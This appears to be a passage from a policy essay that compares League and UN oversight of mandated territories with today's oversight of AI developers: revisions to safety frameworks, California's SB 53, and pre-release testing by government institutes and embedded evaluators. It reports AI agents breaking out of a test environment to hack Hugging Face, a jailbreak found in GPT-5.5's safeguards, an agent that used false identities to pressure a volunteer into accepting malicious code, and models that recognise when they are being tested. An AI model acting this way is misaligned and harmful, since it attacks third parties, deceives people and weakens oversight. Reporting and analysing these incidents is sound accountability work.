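
A score describes a company's promises on one date, and companies revise them. For *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' safety frameworks. He then compared individual promises before and after each of twelve revisions by seven companies. Of about 300 existing promises that changed materially, three quarters became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

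The companies also added 173 new promises. If each addition counts as a strengthening, about 250 changes strengthened the frameworks and 230 weakened them. But an added promise does not necessarily make up for a lost one. Meta's 57 additions in 2026, for example, cannot replace a limit that another company removed.

Zhu checked whether each company's own account of a revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, made clear to readers that a particular promise had changed and in which direction. For 64 per cent of material changes, it did not. The figure falls to 30 per cent on a more generous test that accepts a mention of the general type of promise. On the stricter test, companies failed to identify 70 per cent of weakened promises and 52 per cent of strengthened ones. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

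Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example, used to refer to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020–2024. The company replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", which nobody can measure without first choosing a period, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". In the next version, it kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation and left the difference out of its twelve-item list of changes.

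These results call for some caution because language models did much of the coding, and no other person coded the texts independently of Zhu, who designed the method and settled the disputed cases. The models were versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Different Claude models disagreed noticeably about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, though the overall pattern stayed the same. Zhu stressed that an unannounced change is not proof of concealment. The people who write a summary may just describe the changes they had in mind.

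AI developers made their most important retreat from their safety promises in public. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. In version 3.0 of its framework, published in 2026, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. It explained at length why it had loosened such commitments, but Zhu found that its account omitted 27 of the revision's 86 material changes, even on the generous test.

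A company can argue that pausing alone would only let less careful rivals take the lead. One of the institute's reviewers answered that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If each company's restraint depends on everyone else's, no company has to restrain itself first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement.

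### Reports required by law

California has gone furthest in turning these promises into legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. These developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

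The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and a code of practice for general-purpose models followed in 2025. Companies can choose to sign the code as a way to comply with the Act. Signatories with the most advanced models agree to assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. They must review their safety framework at least once a year. When they update it, they must explain how and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

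New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identified an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of advanced AI.

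The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said it was too early to assess the laws' effects in detail. By July the Future of Life Institute had found that five companies, including Meta and xAI, had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though thresholds often had no numbers and the audits were often not independent. The law's influence is clearest in a separate compliance document that Anthropic began publishing in December 2025, which includes a promise about updates that follows the wording of California's law almost exactly. But Anthropic has since withdrawn three earlier versions of the document, so outsiders cannot check its list of changes against them.

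Zhu's figures do not show companies becoming more open about revisions after SB 53 took effect. On his stricter test, companies failed to identify 60 per cent of material changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 per cent in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect. A company can also easily comply without being very open, because it can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu proposed that the law require such a list.

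The duty to report incidents had an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thought Newsom should not have vetoed his stricter earlier bill. In August, OpenAI asked California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

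Checking the reports that do arrive is another problem. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, were more favourable. They saw the law as a way to gather evidence for better rules later, and thought it gave public bodies a basis for checking companies' claims. Yet they too wanted stronger outside assessment and fuller reporting of serious incidents. They are close to the system they describe, and one has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, while another has joined Anthropic.

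### Who asks the questions

The League's Mandates Commission wrote its own questionnaire. Governments complained about its length and sometimes ignored it, but they could not remove any of its headings. In 1938, Belgium could fill its report with details of soap sales, but the Commission could still ask about forced labour.

California law sets the topics that a safety framework must cover, but each developer still decides much of what it measures and which results count as dangerous. Google DeepMind could therefore remove a number from its own threshold and keep reporting against what remained. A mandatory power would have had similar freedom if it had written the League's questions about its own territory.

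The difference is greater for follow-up questions. Valentine Dannevig could ask a British official about child marriage in Palestine and return to the subject two years later, with a representative there to answer. Fortune's reporter could question Google but had no way to make the company reply. The written parliamentary question about Gemini went to a minister, who could describe the government's expectations but could not speak for Google.

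Researchers who send questionnaires also cannot compel answers. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute emailed nine companies 35 questions on topics including outside testing and the internal use of models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and the institute could only mark them down.

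## Inspection visits to the territories

The Mandates Commission held 37 sessions between 1921 and 1939 but never inspected a mandate. The Trusteeship Council sent its first visiting mission in 1947.

### The visit to Palestine that the League did not make

Proposals for inspection date from the start of the mandates. According to Anker's study for the League of Nations, Haiti's delegate suggested at the League's first Assembly in 1920 that each mandatory power send a yearly "mission of control" to its territories. The mission's members would come, as far as possible, from that power's parliament, and would question the inhabitants about the power's rule. The British historian Arnold Toynbee proposed a bolder scheme, in which international inspectors would answer only to the Mandates Commission.

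The Commission debated a visit in 1925, after it received a petition from the Executive Committee of the Palestine Arab Congress. The Spanish member, who had to report on the petition, found Britain's explanations inadequate and proposed that the Commission consider going to Palestine, as the petitioners had suggested. Theodoli, the chairman, saw no objection in principle and thought visits would help the mandatory powers and the inhabitants as well as the Commission. William Rappard, the Swiss member, had been to Palestine and said the trip had entirely changed his point of view. The Portuguese member pointed out that the Council had just sent commissioners to Greece and Bulgaria, which were not mandates, so it could surely send them to a territory under League supervision.

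Lugard, the British member, called the proposal "quite impracticable". He said a visiting commission would be a court of enquiry with the mandatory power as defendant, and no government could accept that without losing prestige. He would allow an enquiry into a specific point, such as a disputed frontier or a punitive action, if the Council chose the investigators. The Dutch vice-chairman agreed that the lack of inspections was a weakness, but doubted that inspectors could confine themselves to one complaint. He expected them to examine the government's whole policy, which would damage its authority, especially in a disturbed country. Even Rappard opposed a visit by the full Commission, because he feared "an explosion of feeling".

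The argument about prestige had some merit in Palestine, where Arabs and Jews might both have taken a visit as a sign that British policy was open to change. But it applied most strongly in the territories with the most unrest, where the Commission most needed independent information.

The Commission put off a decision. It told the Council that it doubted it could make an adequate recommendation from documents alone, even with a British official present to explain them. The Council asked the Commission only for its best judgement based on the information it had. The League never settled whether the Commission could visit the territories.

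The Council gave its few special commissions narrower tasks. It decided to send investigators to Iraq's border with Turkey in 1924 and its border with Syria in 1931. In 1930 it appointed a commission to settle the claims of Jews and Muslims at the Wailing Wall in Jerusalem. It sent three observers to the Syrian district of Alexandretta in 1936, and arranged for a commission to supervise elections there the next year. In most of these cases, the parties had brought their dispute to the Council. The Council sent none of the commissions to investigate how a mandatory power treated the inhabitants, and it rarely consulted the Mandates Commission about them. In 1932 it did ask the Mandates Commission whether the proposed border between Syria and Iraq suited the interests of the territories. The Mandates Commission had only the investigators' report to go on, and answered that it found nothing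 in the report to show that the border was unsuitable.

### How the UN's visiting missions worked

Article 87(c) of the UN Charter let the Trusteeship Council arrange "periodic visits" to trust territories "at times agreed upon with the administering authority". An administering authority could no longer object to visits in principle, as Lugard had, but it still had a say in their timing. It could also resist an extra visit about a particular problem. When the General Assembly asked for a special mission on the future of the two Togolands in 1955, France replied that the Charter provided only for periodic ones. The Council gave the task to the regular mission due that year, according to a United Nations survey of practice. The Council's rules allowed special investigations if the administering authority agreed, but the Council appointed none under that rule from 1955 to 1966.

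The Charter set no interval between visits. According to a later United Nations survey, the three-year cycle developed partly because the eleven territories lay in three regions (East Africa, West Africa and the Pacific) and the Council sent a mission to one region each year.

For each regular mission, the Council chose four of its member states, two of them administering authorities. Each state nominated one person, usually a member of its delegation to the Council. During the mission, the nominees answered only to the Council. UN staff travelled with them, and local administration officials helped them in each territory. The table, based on the United Nations surveys, shows the membership of several missions and the time they spent in the larger territories.

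| Mission | Members from | Days in the larger territories |
|---|---|---|
| Togoland, 1955 | Australia, India, Syria, United States | French Togoland 19, British Togoland 16 |
| Cameroons, 1955 | Belgium, China, Haiti, United States | French Cameroons 32, British Cameroons 17 |
| Pacific, 1956 | Belgium, Britain, Guatemala, India | New Guinea 35, Pacific Islands 28, Western Samoa 13 |
| East Africa, 1957 | Australia, Burma, France, Haiti | Tanganyika 40, Ruanda-Urundi 22, Somaliland 20 |
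| Cameroons, 1958 | Haiti, India, New Zealand, United States | French Cameroons 23, British Cameroons 16 |
| East Africa, 1960 | New Zealand, Paraguay, United Arab Republic, United States | Ruanda-Urundi 30, Tanganyika 22 |

Forty days every three years was not long for a territory the size of Tanganyika. The Labour MP Eirene White, who had visited in 1954, told the Commons about a man working at a school near Arusha, in the north, who needed a fortnight to reach his home in the south (Hansard, 1955). A short visit also gave governments an easy reply to criticism. The United Kingdom Government began its reply to the 1948 mission, the first to Tanganyika, by noting that the inspectors had reached their conclusions after a "necessarily brief visit".

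The Council told each mission to report on progress towards self-government and to follow up issues raised in the Council's debates and in petitions. A mission could also accept petitions during its visit and investigate them on the spot, though it had to consult the local administration.

The mission's report went first to the administering authority and the Council's members. The public could read it two to four weeks later. After discussing the report, the Council invited the administering authority to consider the findings carefully, and printed the report with the authority's written comments.

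### Western Samoa, 1947

The government to be inspected requested the first mission itself. Samoan leaders had petitioned for self-government in November 1946, and the following April New Zealand, which ran the territory, asked the Trusteeship Council to investigate on the spot. The mission's three members were Francis Sayre, the Council's American president; Pierre Ryckmans, a former governor-general of the Belgian Congo; and Eduardo Cruz-Coke, a Chilean senator (United Nations, 1947). Anker, who had written the League's history of the mandates, was the mission's secretary.

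The mission's members arrived in Samoa on 4 July and left on 28 August, except for Cruz-Coke, who arrived later and left early. The 1956 mission stayed only 13 days. The members met officials, Samoan leaders, European residents and missionaries, and held many of the meetings in private because people gave confidential evidence. They also spent ten days touring the outlying districts by car, boat and canoe and on foot. Two senior New Zealand officials stayed in Apia, the capital, for most of the visit and were constantly available to them.

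On 27 August, before the mission had finished its report, New Zealand's acting prime minister announced a plan for Samoa. Nash (1947), in *Statement Made in the House of Representatives on 27th August, 1947*, proposed a Council of State in which the three Samoan high advisers would sit with New Zealand's representative, and a new legislature in which 14 Samoans would outnumber five elected Europeans and six officials. New Zealand would keep a veto over some subjects, including defence and immigration. The mission adopted its report on 12 September. It also recommended a Council of State, to head a new Government of Western Samoa, and noted with satisfaction how closely New Zealand's plans matched its own.

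Despite the match, New Zealand may not have taken its plan from the inspectors. Its prime minister had discussed political reform with Samoan leaders in 1944, and the government was already considering changes before the mission arrived, according to the United Nations report. New Zealand officials also held their own talks with Samoan leaders during the visit. Nash said that the mission had greatly helped the government examine the position, but also that the government had kept the mission informed of its plans. Either could therefore have borrowed from the other. A draft of New Zealand's plan dated before July would help settle which did.

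The mission's influence on the negotiations is easier to see. Samoan leaders had little reason to accept an offer from New Zealand while the UN might still recommend a better one, and a formal UN recommendation could not reach New Zealand before late 1948. According to the United Nations report, the inspectors therefore held informal meetings and told both sides the general trend of their thinking. They also asked the Samoans for specific proposals, and on 23 July the leaders gave them a plan for a new government. This probably sped up an agreement, whatever its effect on the terms. New Zealand may also have wanted to protect its reputation abroad, which the Ministry for Culture and Heritage's *UN mission arrives in Samoa, 1947* lists among the motives for the country's response to the Samoans.

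New Zealand evidently found the arrangement useful. In 1958 it asked for another separate mission to Samoa, to examine what remained to be done before the trusteeship could end.

### Tanganyika, 1954

Britain was much less pleased with the mission that toured East Africa from July to October 1954. Reid of New Zealand chaired it, and the other members were Eguizabal of El Salvador, Jaipal of India and Mason Sears of the United States. The mission proposed a timetable for political advance in Tanganyika, with a target date for self-government. Reid dissented from this and the other main recommendations. Sears supported the timetable although his country was an administering authority, so an inspector's nationality did not always decide his findings.

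Alan Lennox-Boyd, the Colonial Secretary, told the Commons in March 1955 that the government considered the timetable "wholly unacceptable". He accepted that the UN could enquire into the territory's administration, but said that only Britain could decide what to carry out (Hansard, 1955). He did not object to the mission's advice on training Africans for the civil service, which he said broadly matched Britain's existing intentions. Britain's agreement on that point is therefore poor evidence of the mission's influence.

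Britain and Belgium also protested to Washington about the timetable, according to Key's *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs*. The State Department instructed Sears to tell the Trusteeship Council that his government did not think a timetable realistic for Tanganyika, and he did so in February. Although Sears had been free to reach his own view as an inspector, he had to speak for the United States in the Council. In May, Lennox-Boyd told the Commons that the Council had not endorsed the mission's main political recommendations, according to Hansard (1955).

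Tanganyika nevertheless became independent on 9 December 1961, less than seven years after Britain rejected the timetable. White had shared the government's doubts about a target date, partly because she thought the country might be ready sooner and the date would then hold it back. She had described the mission's date as far ahead, and on this point she forecast better than the inspectors.

The mission can hardly be credited with a date that it did not propose and that Britain had refused to discuss. The growth of African nationalism could by itself explain the speed of the change. But the mission may have helped the nationalists. Lennox-Boyd complained that its report gave "disproportionate emphasis" to the views of the Tanganyika African National Union (TANU), the party that Julius Nyerere later led to independence. If this attention raised TANU's standing at home, the mission affected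 British policy indirectly, but showing this would require evidence from Tanganyika on why people joined the party.

The UN was more receptive to the idea of a timetable than the British government was. By the late 1950s the Council was regularly drafting conclusions on intermediate and final dates for self-government in the trust territories. The mission contributed to this, but the General Assembly had been pressing the Council on self-government since before the inspectors set out. There was also a precedent in Somaliland, where the original trusteeship agreement provided for independence after ten years.

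### Who chose the inspectors, and what they saw

Governments knew well in advance when inspectors would come. In July 1958 the Council was already choosing members for its 1959 missions to the Pacific. A governor had months to repair a hospital or move an awkward official, and his staff helped the inspectors on their travels. Private hearings, such as those in Samoa, gave inspectors some protection against seeing only what the government chose to show them, but they still had to know whom to ask for.

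The 1958 elections also excluded the Soviet Union, a permanent member of the Trusteeship Council that had never served on a visiting mission. It stood for both of the 1959 missions and won three of 13 votes each time, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records* (1958). Its delegate blamed a "voting machine" run by the administering authorities. Andrew Cohen of Britain replied that other countries had failed to vote for it too. The vote count supports him, since at least three of the six voters that were not administering authorities did not vote for the Soviet Union. India and the United Arab Republic regretted the exclusion, as did Burma, which had been unable to vote.

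A Soviet inspector would probably have been the least willing to take a governor's word. But Britain would have found his criticism easier to dismiss than that of Sears, an American, and might have been slower to agree on dates for a visit. The administering authorities had seats on the missions, which gave them some protection, although none of the missions to Africa between 1954 and 1960 included a member from a state that governed a territory being visited.

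### Changes before and after a visit

The UN's records of these missions show the effect of an approaching visit more clearly on the inhabitants than on the government. They contain no letter from an official ordering a reform because inspectors were coming, which would be the best proof that preparing for a visit improved a government's conduct. The Samoan petition had described self-government as an "ultimate aim". According to the United Nations report, Samoan leaders began to press for immediate self-government only after the petition had gone forward and the UN had announced the mission. One spokesman said, "There is no to-morrow, only to-day." The prospect of a visit thus put more pressure on New Zealand before any inspector had landed.

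In the French Cameroons, the government could keep part of the evidence against it from inspectors by banning a party. France dissolved the Union des Populations du Cameroun, a nationalist party, in July 1955, about three months before a mission arrived, and the mission refused to receive messages sent through dissolved organisations. Serious incidents in the territory that April and May had given France another motive, and the timing alone does not show that it had the inspectors in mind.

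The authorities in Tanganyika acted against TANU shortly after the 1954 inspection mission ended its East African tour in October. On 29 October the governor ordered the assets of TANU's Lake Province branch seized, and on 1 November an official refused to register the branch, calling it a threat to peace and good government. By the following April, according to the MP John Hynd, the government had registered only six of TANU's 30 branches. If officials waited for the mission to leave, its presence restrained them for a few weeks. But the law requiring societies to register also dated from 1954, so these decisions may simply have been due that autumn.

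## What AI safety institutes are allowed to test

A UN visiting mission could enter a trust territory only at a time the governing state had agreed to. An AI safety institute depends on the developer for much more. The developer decides whether the institute gets a model before release, which version it gets and how much its staff learn about the safeguards.

### The agreements

By February 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun testing models before their release, according to the list of posts on its website. In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading developers had still not given it early access. Both accounts could be true, because the institute needed only one willing company to begin.

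Later that year, the American institute reached memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI under which it would receive new models before and after their public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Such memoranda record what both sides intend to do, and usually neither side can enforce them in court. The British and American institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published reports on them that November and December.

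On 5 May 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had already renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day, and had expanded its work with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

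Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from across the government could take part in the tests, and some tests could take place in classified settings. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. But NIST did not name the models or make clear how many of the tests came before a release. The number shows that developers were cooperating, but not whether the centre found anything or whether any developer acted on the findings.

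### One test, from access to release

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI tested what the model could do in a cyberattack and how well OpenAI's safeguards prevented misuse. OpenAI described the testing in the model's system card.

The institute received two versions of the model. One was a "representative launch checkpoint", a saved copy close to the version the public would use. The other refused fewer requests about cyberattacks. Testers need a version like this because they cannot tell whether a model that refuses a task could have done it. In its description of the test, OpenAI does not say how many days the institute had either version.

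On AISI's hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in five tries 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.4, though the margins of error overlapped. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The institute thought this attack would take an expert 20 hours. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

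AISI concluded that the model might be able to attack a small, poorly defended network by itself once it was inside. It warned that its simulations lacked many of the defences found in real networks. It also noted that the model's results kept improving as it was allowed to generate more text, up to the limit the testers set. The scores may therefore understate what a patient attacker could do with the model.

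When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards, it found a general way around them after six hours of expert work. The method worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final version worked because the copy it received had a configuration problem.

OpenAI went ahead with the release. Its Safety Advisory Group had judged the safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI reported that the final version blocked every serious attack that its other outside testers had found and verified. But this result covers only those testers' attacks, so it does not show that the final version would have blocked AISI's method or a new one.

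The public learned all this from the system card, which disclosed the embarrassing result, and from AISI's own account, which appeared by early May. The Decoder reported both the successful attack and the failed check from AISI's findings, so the developer and the tester agree on what happened in this case.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Its author, Shakeel Hashim, accepted that the new safeguards might be robust and praised companies for allowing outside tests at all. He objected that the testers could not verify the fix and that OpenAI did not have to listen to them. The configuration problem may well have been an honest mistake. A short delay would presumably have given AISI time to test a corrected copy, but only OpenAI could delay the release.

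### Fixes that followed a finding

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described changes the companies had made after government testing. The table compares these cases with GPT-5.5.

| Date | Tester and finding | Change | Who reported the change |
|---|---|---|---|
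| May to August 2025 | AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | Product fixes, better enforcement of OpenAI's policies and more training for its automated filters | OpenAI, which also relayed AISI's view that the safeguards had improved |
| From July 2025 | CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer | Fixed within one business day | OpenAI |
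| By September 2025 | AISI and CAISI found several weaknesses in the filters that protect Anthropic's models | Patches, and a redesign of the safeguards after one finding | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | AISI found a general way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards | Several updates, which AISI could not verify | OpenAI and AISI |

AISI backed the two companies' September 2025 accounts only in general terms. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which AISI published the next day, referred readers to the companies' posts and confirmed that both had given AISI in-depth access, but listed no findings or fixes of its own. The details of the first three cases therefore come only from the developers.

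The ChatGPT Agent case is the best evidence that a finding caused a change. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws while testing the released version. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI's own checks had missed them, but it fixed them within one working day of CAISI's report, which is hard to explain except by the report. Someone else might have found the flaws later, and might not have told OpenAI.

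It is harder to measure how much AISI helped improve OpenAI's biological safeguards. The two teams met about once a week from May until GPT-5 came out in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tried again. By the end, finding a general way around the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off so many automatic warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it. But OpenAI had also paid for or run more than 5,000 hours of other testing on the same safeguards, and some of the improvement may have come from that.

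Anthropic's redesign may be the largest change in the table. The company said it had "fundamentally" restructured its safeguards to address a whole class of weakness instead of patching a single flaw. It gave no date or cost for the work, and it would have some reason to describe the redesign as a response to government experts even if it had already planned it. The engineers' plans from before the finding would show whether it had.

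In all four cases the institute helped the developer do something it already wanted to do, since no company wants criminals to misuse its product. The accounts include no case of a developer postponing a release because of a finding. The Mandates Commission's clearest successes were similar in that they required little of the governing state. Asking a developer to delay a model by a month while competitors release theirs would be a much harder test of influence.

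### Late access and developers outside the agreements

Access can also come late, as when Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after its release in 2025. OpenAI, by contrast, said in a Future of Life Institute (2025) questionnaire that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. Testers need both, because an early version gives them more time but the developer may change the model before the public gets it.

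By May 2026 the American centre had announced agreements with five developers. Meta was not one of them, though earlier in the year it had let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examine its internal models. Since June 2026 an American executive order has called for developers to show their most advanced models to the government before release, though this is still nominally voluntary.

The institutes do not need an agreement to test an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 the British and American bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it weaker at cyberattacks than the leading closed American models. The same month, AISI reported that two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for most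 of 2025.

Institutes can publish such results without worrying that developers will cut off their access, but they also have the least chance of influencing these developers. If an institute first gets a model on release day, it is too late to prevent harm by fixing it, because people may already have copies that nobody can recall. The institute also learns nothing about how the developer uses the model internally.

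### Evaluators inside the companies

Access to a finished model may come too late, even when it is given on schedule. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checks on the final version could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because the problem had arisen much earlier in development. Apollo also pointed out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, and that many depend as much on the company's own monitoring and procedures as on the model.

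Models also increasingly recognise tests, and may behave differently when they do. GPT-5.5 showed clear signs of suspecting a test in 22.1 per cent of Apollo's samples, compared with 17.3 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. Watching a model do ordinary work inside the company avoids part of this problem.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access like that of its employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic began on 15 October with six people from METR, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). They received company equipment, desks in its offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports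 but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR published its first results under the new arrangement three weeks later. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

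Anthropic's reason is plausible, because competitors would like to read about methods for speeding up AI research. But an outsider cannot check a conclusion when most of the best evidence for it is missing. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

METR had been able to publish more from an earlier exercise, despite having more limited access. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the text in which the models reason before they answer. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. The report was about the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, which may involve fewer trade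 secrets than the speed of research. Still, giving evaluators more access does not necessarily mean that more will be made public.

METR has also found ways to show a developer's influence on what the public reads. In March 2026, it read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, then publicly assessed the redactions (METR, 2026). In May, it published two versions of its review of another Anthropic report, on the risks of models automating research. The second version accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text, and an appendix explained how the two versions differed. Readers could therefore trace some of what happened between the criticism and the revision, which they could not do with the September 2025 posts, although the change was to a report and not to a model.

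OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. The agreements also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees.

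Two of the assessors have described their tasks. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on later models. They will look at training, testing and internal use. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

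Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and gave OpenAI credit for acting voluntarily. He also argued that a set of agreed projects falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. The difference matters because an evaluator with a fixed scope may have to ask the company before following an unexpected lead.

Better access also does not give an evaluator a say in what the company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the new arrangements "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions about developing models. An evaluator inside OpenAI in April 2026 might have noticed the problem with AISI's copy of GPT-5.5 sooner, but OpenAI would still have decided whether to release the model.

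### Candour and the fear of losing access

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that a company tells a partner things it would not tell an inspector. The two September 2025 accounts give this some support. OpenAI let AISI see unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal rules on biological misuse and the reasoning of the model that monitored users. It also built special versions for the testers and switched off some protections so that the testers could study others separately. Anthropic shared a list of known weaknesses and its filters' live scores for each request, and its staff were in touch with the testers daily during critical periods.

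A law could require a company to hand over a model and its documents, but it would be harder to make engineers spend three months building custom versions for people who are trying to break their work. However, both accounts come from companies that have an interest in showing that voluntary oversight works, and neither compares it with compulsory oversight. Bank staff may talk frankly to examiners even though the law requires the bank to admit them. The EU's AI Office, which can demand information from developers, may eventually provide a fairer comparison.

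The opposing argument is that a tester that can be shut out will soften its reports. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered no. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges pointed out that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges also thought METR was too small for the task and too close to the people it was checking. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from the same research centre as some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

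These facts give METR a motive to be gentle, but they are not evidence that it has been. Its November report is some evidence that it has not been, since METR told readers at the start how much Anthropic had removed.

AISI has also published unwelcome findings about companies whose cooperation it needs. Its *Incident Report* (2026) described a cyber test in July in which AI agents had internet access and the developers' filters were switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent created false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

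The report also criticised AISI for being too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, for setting some tasks incorrectly and for having no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. The report is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears, because the institute had caused an incident that affected outsiders and could hardly have kept it secret. It had to explain its own part, and naming the models helped it do so.

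A finding from September is better evidence, because nothing comparable obliged AISI to publish it. The institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models. It said this in the title and summary of a public post rather than leaving OpenAI to mention it in a system card.

Published criticism shows only that a tester is sometimes willing to criticise. When a tester tones down or leaves out a finding, the public normally can't tell, so the most useful evidence would be the drafts that testers and developers exchange. The two versions of METR's May review show a little of that process. Nothing similar is public for CAISI's 40 evaluations. CAISI's recent silence may also have more to do with pressure from the US government than with fear of the companies.

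A right of access protects a tester that has already decided to be blunt. Britain was angry about the UN's 1954 mission to Tanganyika, but the UN kept its access and sent another mission three years later. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, and after that each will need the company's consent to return. A right of access would not necessarily make a tester blunter, however. The Mandates Commission was often gentle even with governments that had a treaty duty to report to it, and testers who meet a company's engineers every week may become gentle too.

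## Petitions from the inhabitants

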